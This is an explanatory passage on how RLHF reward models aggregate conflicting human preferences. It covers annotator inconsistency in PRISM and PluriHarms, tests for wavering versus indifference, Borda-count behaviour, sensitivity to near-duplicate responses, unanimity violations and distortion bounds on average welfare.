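To see whether the problem occurs in real annotation data, Ghafouri and colleagues looked for annotators who had rated the same or nearly the same material more than once. In PRISM they found 44 cases in which one person had scored the same response, from the same model to the same prompt, at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. The average difference was 35 points. They then classified each case by what they judged could have caused it.

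| Classification | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's question | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing with a statement about insurrection | 63 and 85 |

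The classification depends heavily on the researchers' own rules. They called a case a non-attitude when they could think of no reasonable preference that the content might involve, so greetings were bound to qualify. All 25 non-attitudes concern generic exchanges or factual questions. Only four of the 44 cases involved contested values, and none of those four was a non-attitude. PRISM thus gives little direct evidence that people lack preferences on the questions that worry the researchers most. Comparison between responses could also explain some of the swings in scores. PRISM's annotators saw competing responses side by side, and a plain greeting may deserve a lower score next to a livelier one.

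The 44 cases also don't show how common the problem is, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. The paper reports a looser comparison, in which 136 of 683 pairs of ratings (20%) by the same person on near-identical prompts differed by at least 15 points. But in more than half of those 136 pairs the responses were different, and annotators are supposed to score different responses differently. The same difficulty affects the paper's statement that the typical PRISM annotator gave conflicting scores on 56% of similar pairs.

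PluriHarms, a dataset published in 2026, can be used to test whether annotators rate a prompt differently when its wording changes. Its annotators rate how harmful it would be for an AI system to answer a given prompt, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar prompts that had been rated by up to 100 people, and judged three of the pairs to be equivalent in meaning. For these three, an annotator's two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a similar request that used different technical terms.

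The rate of large differences ranged from 5% for two harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs to 24% for the reactor prompts. Wording may explain this, though the reactor prompts don't ask quite the same thing. One asks how to raise reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms, and the other asks how to maximise power output. Annotators rated the first prompt 15 points higher on average, as we would expect if many of them noticed a real difference in tone or intent.

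In the other four pairs, one prompt was meant to be clearly worse, for instance by asking for a more graphic description of cruelty to an animal. In 8% of cases, an annotator rated the milder prompt as more harmful by over 15 points, which the researchers take as a sign of a non-attitude. A person who picked numbers at random between 0 and 100 would do this about 36% of the time. If every such reversal came from random answers, those answers would therefore make up about 22% of the total, an upper limit that is still high enough to matter. But a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent and which were worse, and the researchers concede that others might disagree.

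### Absent, or only weak?

Ghafouri and colleagues infer from unstable answers that some annotators have no preference. Another interpretation is that these annotators have a weak preference. Economists and psychologists often describe choice with a random utility model, such as the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person tends to choose one option but doesn't choose it every time. Someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on such a preference can be defensible.

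A weak preference is hard to distinguish from no preference. An annotator who picks her favourite option 75% of the time, independently on each occasion, will give the same answer twice in 62.5% of cases, compared with 50% for one who guesses. The paper recommends including 15 to 20 repeated items in each annotator's work, but with 20 items the standard error of either rate is about 11 percentage points, so the two annotators would often be mistaken for each other. If she picks her favourite only 60% of the time, the rate falls to 52%, and it would take about 2,500 repeated items for the gap from guessing to reach two standard errors.

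Repeated items can therefore identify annotators whose answers carry little information, but they can't show that a particular annotator has no preference. According to the paper's appendix, an extreme non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference may produce the same behaviour.

A developer learns little about values from an annotator with a weak preference or from one with no preference, but the difference matters a good deal for what to do next. A weak preference can be measured by asking more often, and it may become stronger if the annotator gets more time or information. If there is no preference, asking again only produces more random clicks. If the clicks instead follow an irrelevant cue, such as which response is longer, the reward model will learn that cue.

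Carelessness is an incomplete explanation for annotators' inconsistencies. The paper reports that these inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks, and that they vary with content and wording. However, passing a check doesn't rule out carelessness on other items, because people can be attentive during the check and tired forty items later.

### Who disappears when inconsistent annotators are dropped

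According to the paper's abstract, removing the less consistent annotators from PluriHarms changes the majority label, harmful or not, for 18.6% of prompts and moves mean harm ratings by more than 13 points out of 100.

Ghafouri and colleagues split the annotators at the median level of inconsistency, and the more consistent half gave harm ratings that averaged 13.2 points higher. If both halves supplied equal numbers of ratings, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by about half that, or 6.6 points.

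The 18.6% comes from a simulation of small annotation budgets. For each prompt, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority vote on whether the harm rating exceeded 50. They compared draws from all annotators with draws from only the more consistent half and only the less consistent half. In the detailed account, 17 prompts changed label with the more consistent half and 11 with the less consistent half, but the account does not derive the 18.6% from these counts. It also lacks a comparison with a random half of the annotators. A random half would also change some close votes, so part of the effect may be unrelated to consistency.

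A deeper problem is how the researchers measured inconsistency for this analysis. They had three language models sort the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, then divided the variation in each person's ratings within a theme by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings. They did not ask anyone the same question twice. Someone who rates every privacy prompt near 90 and every medical prompt near 20 gets a low score and counts as consistent. Someone who objects to a request for a pupil's home address, but not to a question about how schools store grades, gives more varied ratings within the privacy theme and counts as less consistent, even though she may have the more carefully formed view.

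Annotators who were less consistent by this measure tended to give lower harm ratings on average (a correlation of −0.65). Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable annotators make harm judgments too permissive. But people who judge case by case might also be more permissive than people who object to a whole subject, in which case filtering out inconsistent annotators would remove a point of view. The correlation is consistent with both explanations, and there is no independent standard for how harmful the prompts are that could help decide between them.

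Filtering out inconsistent annotators would at least not remove an obvious demographic group. In a statistical model of 97 PluriHarms annotators, age, gender, ethnicity, education, income and politics explained almost none of the differences in how inconsistent they were. But a pool can still lose many of its permissive members while keeping its demographic balance. The consequences also depend on which of the roles Coyne distinguishes the annotators have. A developer who treats annotators as evidence about a fact may reasonably give unreliable ones less weight. If the annotators speak for a community or hold authority, removing people because their answers vary comes close to denying them a say.

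Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting by consistency would improve a reward model. They more firmly recommend collecting data that could answer the question. For 10,000 annotations at 50 cents each, repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 budget.

### Three worlds behind an even split

In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) use mathematics to determine exactly what such repeats can and can't reveal. They consider a population of annotators and a single pair of responses, A and B. When asked, each person either prefers A, prefers B or gives what the paper calls a non-binary response, such as a tie, an abstention or a refusal to compare. A forced choice hides non-binary responses, and the model assumes that a person with no preference then picks A or B with equal probability.

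Count a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1. Let $m$ be one person's average answer over many hypothetical askings, so that someone who picks A 95% of the time has $m = 0.9$. Three quantities describe the population:

- $\mu$ (mu) is the average of $m$ over all people, and measures which way the population leans.
- $\tau$ (tau) is the variance of $m$ between people, and measures persistent disagreement.
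- $\alpha$ (alpha) is the share of responses in which there is no preference either way.

Since the coin tosses cancel out on average, the share of forced choices for A is $(1+\mu)/2$. This one number is all that anonymous forced choices reveal, however many the developer collects. Any combination of the other two quantities that satisfies

$$0 \le \alpha \le 1-|\mu|, \qquad 0 \le \tau \le 1-\alpha-\mu^2$$

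produces exactly the same data. If the vote is 60 to 40, then $\mu = 0.2$, and the share of missing preferences could be anything from zero to 80%. At the upper end, a fifth of responses express a preference, always for A, and coin tosses divide the rest equally.

An even split among annotators is the most ambiguous result. It could come from a population in which everyone wavers, one divided into two firm camps, or one in which nobody cares. The developer can tell these populations apart only by changing the question.

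| Population | One forced choice each | Same person asked twice | Abstention allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers between A and B | 50% choose A | Answers differ 50% of the time | Nobody abstains |
| Two firm camps of equal size | 50% choose A | Answers never differ | Nobody abstains |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% choose A | Answers differ 50% of the time | Everyone abstains |

Asking annotators the same question twice identifies two firm camps but can't separate wavering from indifference. Letting them abstain identifies indifference but can't distinguish wavering from a firm division. Saravanan and colleagues prove in general that repeats recover $\tau$, that abstention recovers $\alpha$, and that a developer who wants both quantities needs both methods. A better algorithm can't recover either quantity from the original votes, because they don't contain the information.

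The result matters in practice because the three populations call for different treatment. Averaging is reasonable when annotators waver, but if they are split into firm camps, the developer has to decide whether to serve each camp separately. If nobody has a preference, the developer should ask a different question or leave the pair out.

### Asking the same person twice

The calculation behind the repeat test is short. Multiply two answers together: the product is +1 if they agree and −1 if they differ. For two different people chosen at random, the average product is $\mu^2$. For one person asked twice, it is the average of $m^2$, which equals $\mu^2 + \tau$ by the definition of variance. The probability that two answers differ is half of one minus the average product. Subtracting one such probability from the other gives

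$$\tau = 2\,\big(D_{\text{different people}} - D_{\text{same person}}\big)$$

where $D$ is the rate at which two answers differ.

In the 60/40 vote on the deposit question, two different annotators will disagree in $2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 = 48\%$ of cases. If annotators who see the question again change their answer 10% of the time, persistent disagreement is $2 \times (0.48 - 0.10) = 0.76$, out of a maximum of 0.96 for a 60/40 vote. One population that fits these figures has 61% of people choosing the letter about 95% of the time and 39% choosing the lawyer about 95% of the time. The inequality above also implies that no more than 20% of responses can lack a preference.

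Now suppose that annotators change their answer 48% of the time. They disagree with themselves as often as with each other, so none of the disagreement is persistent. Everyone has the same 60% chance of choosing the letter. The original votes are the same as in the first case, but there are no camps to serve separately.

The formula assumes that, for a given person, the second answer is independent of the first. Memory breaks this assumption. Suppose that in the population without camps, half of the annotators recognise the question and repeat their earlier answer to be consistent. Only the other half can change their answers, so the rate of changed answers falls from 48% to 24%, and the formula gives a persistent disagreement of 0.48 when there is none. The error might also go in the other direction, if annotators take a repeated question as a hint that their first answer was wrong.

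Spacing the two questions apart reduces the effect of memory. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest putting at least 20 items between them, and preferably asking them in separate sessions. But over a long gap people may learn something or change their minds, and the formula would count this as wavering. Converse's respondents were interviewed months apart, so some of their changed answers may have the same explanation.

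The amount of data needed is another obstacle. The quantities have to be estimated separately for each pair of responses, but developers often show each pair to only one person. Saravanan and colleagues derive how much data would guarantee a correct decision between averaging, serving people separately and asking again. For a single pair whose true values lie 0.1 away from the decision thresholds, their formula gives about 61,000 forced choices, 15,000 repeated pairs of answers and 960 answers with abstention allowed, for 95% confidence. These figures cover the worst case, and their simulations succeeded with only 512 forced choices and at most 64 answers of each other kind. However, the simulations used artificial data that matched the model's assumptions, so they test the algebra but not whether real annotators behave as the model assumes.

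Because the formula is a simple difference, a developer with only a few answers to each prompt can average it over many prompts. The developer could then learn, for example, that disagreement about medical advice is mostly persistent and disagreement about jokes mostly isn't, without knowing the figure for any particular prompt.

Even a perfect estimate of $\tau$ doesn't explain why annotators disagree. Two annotators may disagree persistently because one always reads "helpful" as informative and the other always reads it as supportive, because they have different values, or because they make different guesses about the tenant's situation. Saravanan and colleagues state that persistence is a statistical property and doesn't establish a difference of values. It also doesn't identify which groups hold which views. To learn whether a disputed word is responsible, a developer could define it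 and see whether the disagreement shrinks.

### Allowing people not to choose

The coin-toss assumption makes forced choice look more reliable than it is. People without a preference may well favour the longer response or the one on the left, and the majority can then choose the response that fewer people prefer. Suppose that of 100 annotators, 33 prefer A, 27 prefer B and 40 have no preference. If 70% of the undecided choose B because it is longer, B receives 28 of their votes and A receives 12. B then wins 55 to 45, although more annotators prefer A. Saravanan and colleagues show that when the direction of such a bias is unknown, forced choices no longer reveal even the net preference.

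A "no preference" button would have shown the 33 and the 27 directly. It would also keep indifferent annotators from being counted as opponents. If 60 annotators prefer A and the other 40 toss a coin, B gets about 20 votes even though nobody prefers it.

A "no preference" button can distort the answers. Annotators paid by the item have a reason to press it whenever a comparison takes effort, which would inflate the share of missing preferences. The button's label also matters, because "equally good", "I can't judge" and "these can't be compared" are different answers that a single button merges. The last answer raises the problem of options that cannot be ranked, which counting abstentions doesn't resolve.

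### When several answers are acceptable

A forced choice also does not record whether the rejected response was acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this in Malaysia, where even the question of when the country became independent has two defensible answers. The Federation of Malaya gained independence in 1957, then joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia in 1963. An annotator who has to pick one date may find the other acceptable too.

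The researchers used recurring topics from Malaysian forums, social media and podcasts to write prompts for which cultural or regional background might affect judgment. Three language models each responded to every prompt. Twenty participants from different ethnic groups and regions judged the responses, with three people assigned to each prompt. They marked each response as acceptable or not and gave a short reason. They could accept all the responses or none. After filtering, the data contained 107 prompts and 963 judgments, 625 of them acceptances.

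For 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), two or more responses were each accepted by at least two of the three people. Chua and colleagues call those of these responses that don't come first a "hidden consensus", which a method that keeps only the top response would discard. They argue that these often reflect a coherent local or practical point of view.

The 79% figure is weak evidence of distinct viewpoints. Participants accepted 65% of all responses. If each judgment were an independent draw at that rate, with no cultural viewpoints involved, about 80% of prompts would still have two or more majority-supported responses. The figure mainly reflects how often people found responses acceptable, so the case for distinct viewpoints has to rest on the written reasons.

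A second finding has a similar weakness. When the researchers kept only the most accepted response to each prompt, the response in position A won 57 prompts, B won 36 and C won 14, although B had more acceptances in total than A. They present this as a distortion caused by picking winners. But ties are common with three judges per prompt, and the paper doesn't give the tie-breaking rule. If all three positions were equally popular and every tie went to the earliest letter, A would win about 56 prompts, B 31 and C 19. So tie-breaking may explain most of A's lead.

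The study's method is more persuasive than its percentages. The researchers asked about each response separately and found that most of the responses that would have lost a pairwise comparison were acceptable to most of the people who judged them. Pairwise comparisons don't record this. A standard reward model still gives the losing response a score, but policy training can make an acceptable answer very rare, as in the deposit example. Judgments of acceptability also leave out information, because an annotator who accepts both dates may still prefer one.

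## How one reward model adds up conflicting preferences

When annotators disagree, fitting one reward model to their pooled comparisons combines their preferences much as the Borda count would, even if nobody chose that voting rule. The rule has consequences a developer might not expect.

### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotator's judgment but is not an input to the reward model. Hidden context can include the annotator's identity, mood and understanding of the instructions.

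Their main example is a chatbot that helps high-school students with college admissions. The company asks its customers whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers come from high-income families and prefer other content, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. Most users benefit slightly, but poorer students lose information they need to work out how to afford college.

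Suppose that 80% of students have high incomes and lose one unit of utility when the chatbot mentions the grant, while the other 20% gain 20 units. Mentioning it raises average utility by 3.2 units, but 80% of the students would vote against it. The comparisons don't record how much students gain or what their incomes are. If the prompts had included income, the reward model could have learned to score the grant highly for the students who need it.

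A developer can also create hidden context by combining data collected under different instructions. For one part of Anthropic's public dataset, annotators chose the more helpful response, and for the other part the more harmless one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part and on both together, without labelling the combined data to show which instruction applied. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52.4% of these prompts, the model trained on harmlessness for 3.7%, and the combined model for 25.1%. On ordinary requests, the harmlessness model scored the more helpful response higher 49.5% of the time, no better than chance, compared with 68.2% for the combined model. The combined model was therefore a compromise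 between the two goals, although nobody had decided how to weigh them.

### The Borda count

The 60/40 vote on the tenant's deposit shows how the rule works. Sixty annotators prefer A (the drafted letter) to B (the advice to see a lawyer), so A gets the higher score when these are the only two responses. If we add C, a slightly clumsier paraphrase of B, everyone ranks it just below B and nobody changes their mind about A and B. Then 60 annotators rank the responses A, B, C, and 40 rank them B, C, A.

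| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The last column is the Borda count, a response's average share of wins against the others. B now has the highest count, and a Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to these votes also ranks B first. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, the fitted scores always rank responses in the order of their Borda counts. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation behind the proof to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who was working out how to score tournaments in 1929.

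The proof is short. When the loss is at its minimum, a tiny change in any one score leaves it unchanged. Setting the derivative with respect to $r(y)$ to zero gives, for every response $y$,

$$\sum_{z \neq y} \sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) = \sum_{z \neq y} P(y \text{ chosen over } z)$$

The left side is the number of wins the fitted model predicts for $y$ against the other responses, and the right side is the number it actually has. If we add one half to both sides, as if each response also tied with itself, the left side becomes $f(r(y))$, where $f(t)=\sum_z \sigma(t-r(z))$ is the same function for every response. Since $f$ increases with $t$, a response with more actual wins must have a higher score.

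In the example, the fitted scores are about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. They imply these predictions:

| Contest | Annotators' choices | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The model matches each response's total number of wins (1.2 for A, for example) but gets all three contests wrong. One score per response can't reproduce these votes, and matching the totals reverses the result between A and B.

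Policy training then magnifies the reversal. Suppose A and B are equally likely under the reference policy and the penalty weight $\lambda$ is 0.1. The trained policy picks A over B about 98% of the time before the data includes C, and less than 5% of the time afterwards.

The theorem assumes that the developer has enough votes to know every win share exactly and compares every pair equally often. It also assumes that each response can take any score, whatever scores the others have, and that the loss has a minimum, which a small penalty on large scores guarantees. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly, but in a small simulation, Siththaranjan and colleagues found that learned scores followed the Borda count closely and departed from average utility.

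Many datasets contain only two responses to each prompt, and the Borda count is then each response's share of the vote. The voting rule matters more when annotators compare larger sets, such as the four to nine responses per prompt used to train InstructGPT.

### Why near-duplicates matter

C helps B by giving it an opponent it always beats. Voting theorists call such near-identical options clones and have long known that the Borda count is sensitive to them. Halpern and colleagues argue that clones are especially likely with language models. A model's answers to one prompt tend to make the same few points in different words, and how many versions of each point annotators see depends partly on chance. Anyone who supplies candidate responses could also promote B deliberately by adding slightly worse versions of it.

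The reversal in the example depends on how many people prefer B to C. If only 75% do, B's average is 57.5% and A stays ahead with 60%. Adding an exact copy of C then gives B a second 75% win and raises its average to 63.3%, so B overtakes A even though the copy provides no new information about anyone's preferences.

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that the standard fit is sensitive to near-duplicate responses and proposes a correction. The correction treats every possible response as a point in space, with similar responses close together. Each response in the data gets a weight equal to the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights.

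For example, three responses at three corners of a square have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If the developer adds a near-copy of the third, the first two keep almost the same influence, with weights of 0.34 and 0.24, and the third shares the remaining 0.42 with its copy. Procaccia and colleagues prove that, with this weighting, the change in the fitted scores becomes arbitrarily small as the new response gets closer to an existing one.

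The correction doesn't put A first in the original deposit example. If A has half of the weight, B and C have a quarter each, and each response's contest with itself counts as a tie, the weighted average is 55% for A and 57.5% for B. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes that annotators choose almost evenly between nearly identical responses, and here everyone prefers B to C. If fewer than 90% did, the weights would put A first. They also do so in the version where 75% prefer B to C and there are two copies of C. If B and the copies share half of the weight equally, A leads B by 55% to 53.3%.

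Procaccia and colleagues tested the method on a single request, "Describe Paris". OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. When the researchers added near-duplicate descriptions, the topic that the standard reward model scored highest changed from romance to art, while the weighted model's scores stayed about the same. The researchers note that the test doesn't measure how often near-duplicates cause this problem in real data, where answers may be more balanced.

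The method also requires a measure of similarity, such as the distance between embeddings (the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent texts). If an embedding places A and B close together because both discuss landlords and deposits, the method will count two real alternatives as copies. If it places B and C far apart because their tone differs, the method will count a paraphrase as a separate alternative. The developer must also specify the whole space of possible responses. Halpern and colleagues conclude that developers no longer have to find duplicates but must instead decide which responses count as close.

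### Majority labels and the case for Borda

According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the reward model. In the deposit example, A then beats both B and C, and B beats C. A reward model fitted to such labels follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win. A has two wins, B one and C none, so A comes first again.

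A response that beats every other response by a majority always comes first under the Copeland rule, so paraphrases of B can't displace A. Paraphrases can change the result when no response beats all the others. Majorities may prefer A to B, B to some response D, and D to A, even though every annotator has a consistent ranking. In such a cycle, each paraphrase of B gives A another win.

Because majority labels don't record the size of each majority, the 20% of customers who need the information in the Pell Grant example would have no influence on the score. The method also requires several people to judge the same pair, so it can't be used on datasets with one annotator per prompt, such as PRISM.

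Whether the Borda count's choice of B in the deposit example is a mistake depends on what C is. Suppose the votes stay the same, but C is a different suggestion, such as asking a tenants' association to negotiate, rather than a paraphrase of B. Then 40% of annotators rank A last, behind two real alternatives, while nobody ranks B last, so B looks like a sensible compromise. A rule that uses only votes can't choose B in this case but not in the original one.

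Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count tends to select such compromises. It favours responses that many people find acceptable over those backed by a narrower majority, and it lowers the scores of polarising ones. Critics object that this rewards bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda count ranks responses by average utility when hidden context acts like random noise that is independent for each response and follows the same distribution. Passing moods and slips of attention might fit this condition. Income doesn't fit it in the Pell Grant example, because it has a large effect on the value of one kind of response. The Borda count depends on where each person ranks a response, not on how much they gain from it, so it gives extreme utilities less influence than an average would. That hurts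 the poorer students, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous too.

Developers have alternatives to both rules. Nash learning trains a policy directly on win rates between responses, and distributional reward models estimate a range of scores for each response. Theorists use a measure called distortion to compare how much average welfare different methods can lose.

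### Reasons to misreport

Annotators who know how a developer combines their votes can sometimes get a result they prefer by voting against their own opinion. In the deposit example, A's 60 supporters prefer B to C. If they all claim to prefer C, B's share against C falls from 100% to 40%, and its average falls from 70% to 40%. A then wins because its average is still 60%. Only 21 of the 60 would need to do this. Siththaranjan and colleagues take the general point from the philosopher Michael Dummett, who wrote about manipulation of the Borda count in 1998.

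Voting rules other than the Borda count have this problem too. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that, with three or more possible winners, every voting rule that doesn't use chance either lets one voter always decide the winner or sometimes lets a voter get a better result by misreporting their preferences. In practice, annotators rarely know how others voted or which other responses are in the data, and a single vote among thousands seldom changes anything. The risk is greater when there are few annotators. In Anthropic's public dataset, 28 people made most of the judgments, so a few of them acting together could have had a noticeable effect.

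### Reversing a unanimous preference

The Borda theorem assumes that each response can be scored independently. In practice, a reward model computes all its scores from shared parameters, because it must also score responses that no annotator has seen. The Borda count guarantees that if every annotator prefers one response to another, the preferred response gets the higher score. A reward model with shared parameters can violate this property, which is called unanimity or Pareto optimality.

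Suppose the reward model can detect only how much practical detail a response contains, which is 1 for A, 0 for B and 0.1 for the wordier C. Its scores must be proportional to this number. The best fit gives about 0.31 points per unit of detail, because most annotators prefer A to both others. C therefore scores 0.03 and B scores 0, although every annotator prefers B to C.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, prove that a reward model can reverse a unanimous preference even when its features are rich enough to express every annotator's ranking. They study linear reward models, which multiply each feature by a weight and add the results. In their setting, any one annotator's weights would respect every unanimous preference, so acceptable weights always exist. But they construct an example with six responses and two groups of annotators in which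 the best-fitting weights reverse a preference that both groups share. The result holds for the Bradley–Terry loss and a wide range of others. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, note a wrong parameter value in the proof, but say that the result still holds after correcting it.

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains how a reward model combines conflicting preferences. When annotators disagree about a pair of responses, a larger gap between the responses' scores lowers the loss on some votes and raises it on others, which limits how large the model's weights can grow. The weights then resemble a fixed budget, and a comparison has more influence over how the fit divides this budget if many other comparisons point in the same direction or if its two responses differ greatly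 in their features.

Their simplest example has one annotator and imposes the limit directly. With numbers filled in, three responses have features (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−0.1, 0.1). The annotator values the two features at 0.5 and 1, so the responses are worth 0.5, 0 and 0.05 to her. If the weight vector must have length 1, the best fit is about (0.998, 0.055). The scores are then 1.00, 0 and −0.09, so the third response ranks below the second even though she prefers the third. Two of the three comparisons involve the first response, which differs from the others mainly in the first feature, so that feature receives nearly all of the weight.

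More flexible reward models don't remove the problem entirely. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail for polynomials of any fixed degree and for small neural networks of any fixed width of two or more, with suitable limits on their parameters. Majority labels don't help either, since according to Ge and colleagues, every linear method that uses only the majority's choice on each pair can reverse a unanimous preference.

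These theorems show that some datasets cause the failure, but they give little indication of how common it is. They also assume fixed features, while developers often train the features along with the rest of the reward model. And the annotators in a large pool will rarely all agree. Hollender and Kraiczy consider the result more relevant when a few written principles replace the annotators. A reward model could then score a response higher than one that is more helpful, more honest and less harmful.

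Researchers have proposed several fixes. Ge and colleagues adapt the Copeland rule to linear rewards and add every unanimous preference as a constraint. Hollender and Kraiczy keep the usual kind of training but change the data. They show that, for linear rewards and under suitable assumptions, the learned reward respects unanimous preferences when the differences between compared options point equally often in every direction in feature space and the two options are always the same distance apart. Developers would have to approximate that balance by choosing or reweighting comparisons.

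Nasipuri and colleagues take the data as given and penalize the reward model each time it reverses a unanimous or majority preference. On a dataset that records each annotator's choices separately, their linear reward model made 16.12% fewer of these reversals than one fitted with the Bradley–Terry loss. So the reversals occur with real annotators as well as in constructed examples, at least for linear models. The figure doesn't separate unanimous preferences from those of a bare majority.

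## How much average welfare comparisons can secure

A developer who sets aside fairness between groups and asks only that a system serve people well on average still needs information that votes may lack. Suppose 60% of users prefer response A to response B by 0.1 units of utility, and the other 40% prefer B by 1.0. B is better on average by 0.4 × 1.0 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.34. If the 60% instead prefer A by 1.0 and the 40% prefer B by only 0.1, A is better on average by 0.56. When everyone picks the response they prefer, both populations vote 60 to 40 for A, so no analysis of the votes can tell them apart.

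Real choices are noisy, and the noise helps the majority pick the response with higher average welfare. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people with a weak preference often pick the other response, and how often depends on $\beta$, which sets how closely choices follow utility. With $\beta = 5$, someone who prefers A by 0.1 picks it 62% of the time, while someone who prefers B by 1.0 picks B 99% of the time. A then gets 38% of the votes in the first population and 75% in the second, so the majority is right in both.

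This help is limited because a person's probability of choosing a response cannot exceed 100%, however strongly they prefer it. If the 60% prefer A by 0.4 instead of 0.1, B is still better on average, by 0.16, but A wins 53% of the votes. A would also win 53% if every user preferred it by 0.025. If one person answered many times, we could infer the size of their utility gap from how often they chose each response. But votes from different people give only the average of their choice probabilities, which can favor A even when the average utility gap favors B.

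Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, describe the resulting bias as a hidden weighting. For linear reward models and normally distributed features, they show that RLHF recovers a weighted average of people's utilities, in which people whose choices are nearly certain get the least weight. They conclude that RLHF ignores the people with the strongest preferences, but their formula implies a milder effect. As someone's preferences get stronger, their weight shrinks while their utility grows, and the product of the two levels off. Someone with very strong preferences therefore still counts, but for little more than someone with firm preferences.

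They also find that if people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, the response that most people choose always has the higher average utility. Many standard economic models of choice assume such symmetry. The sign estimator relies on it and replaces the logistic loss with a method that fits scores to agree with as many choices as possible. Aouad and colleagues tested the estimator in a simulation with artificial users calibrated to real ones, without imposing symmetry. It ranked 8% of pairs against the population's average preference, compared with 12% for standard RLHF. Symmetry fails, though, when a minority has much more at stake than the majority, as with the students who need to hear about the Pell Grant.

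### Distortion

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average welfare a method can lose. They assume that every user's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that users choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, for the population where this ratio is highest. A distortion of 1 means the method always achieves the best possible average utility, and 2 means it may achieve only half of that. The measure assumes unlimited data, so it counts only losses that more votes would not reduce.

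They prove that when each user gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

once there are many possible responses. At $\beta = 5$ this is about 2.5, so in the worst case users get about 40% of the best achievable welfare.

The proof uses a population whose votes contain no information. With $\beta = 5$, about 20% of users value one special response at 1 and all others at 0. The other 80% value the special response at 0 and the others at 0.1. The few strong preferences and the many weak ones cancel, so every pair of responses splits the vote evenly. The special response has an average utility of 0.20 and each of the others 0.08, a ratio of about 2.5, but a developer can only guess which response is special. The votes cancel because ten people with a utility gap of 0.1 move the vote about 2.5 times as far as one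 person with a gap of 1.0.

If users give several comparisons each, a method could look for patterns within one person's answers. But the bound still applies to any method that never favours a response that loses every majority contest. One such method is the Borda count, which RLHF follows when there is no limit on how far the policy can move from the reference policy. Gölz and colleagues prove that the Borda count's distortion is at most the square of the expression above.

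| $\beta$ | Chance that a user picks a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Share of best welfare that the best method can guarantee | Share that the Borda count is proved to guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 92% | 85% |
| 2 | 88% | 76% | 58% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 39% | 16% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 20% | 4% |

Noisier annotators allow better guarantees because their votes reflect the strength of their preferences more closely, but a developer needs more of those votes to get a precise estimate.

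### RLHF with a limit on drift

In practice the trained policy has to stay near the reference policy, and Gölz and colleagues find that under this limit RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with $\beta$. To illustrate their proof, suppose that 99.8% of the candidate responses in a dataset are versions of C, an excellent answer written by a stronger model, and the rest are A or B. Of the users, 97.5% value C at 1, A at 0.2 and B at 0, while the other 2.5% value B at 1 and both A and C at 0. With $\beta = 5$, A beats C in 3.0% of comparisons and B beats C in 3.1%. Users choose A over B 71% of the time, but the dataset contains so few comparisons between A and B that they hardly affect the fit, and B gets a higher score than A.

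This would do no harm if the policy could learn to write C, which scores highest. But suppose the model being trained almost never writes C and produces A and B equally often. A drift limit can allow probability to shift between A and B while keeping C rare. RLHF then puts nearly all the probability on B, which is worth 0.025 on average, although A is worth 0.195. Users get about an eighth of the value they could have had. A similar example at $\beta = 10$ leaves them with one part in 500, but it needs a dataset even more dominated by C. If the developer selects the two responses in each comparison together instead of drawing them independently, RLHF's distortion can be arbitrarily large for any value of $\beta$.

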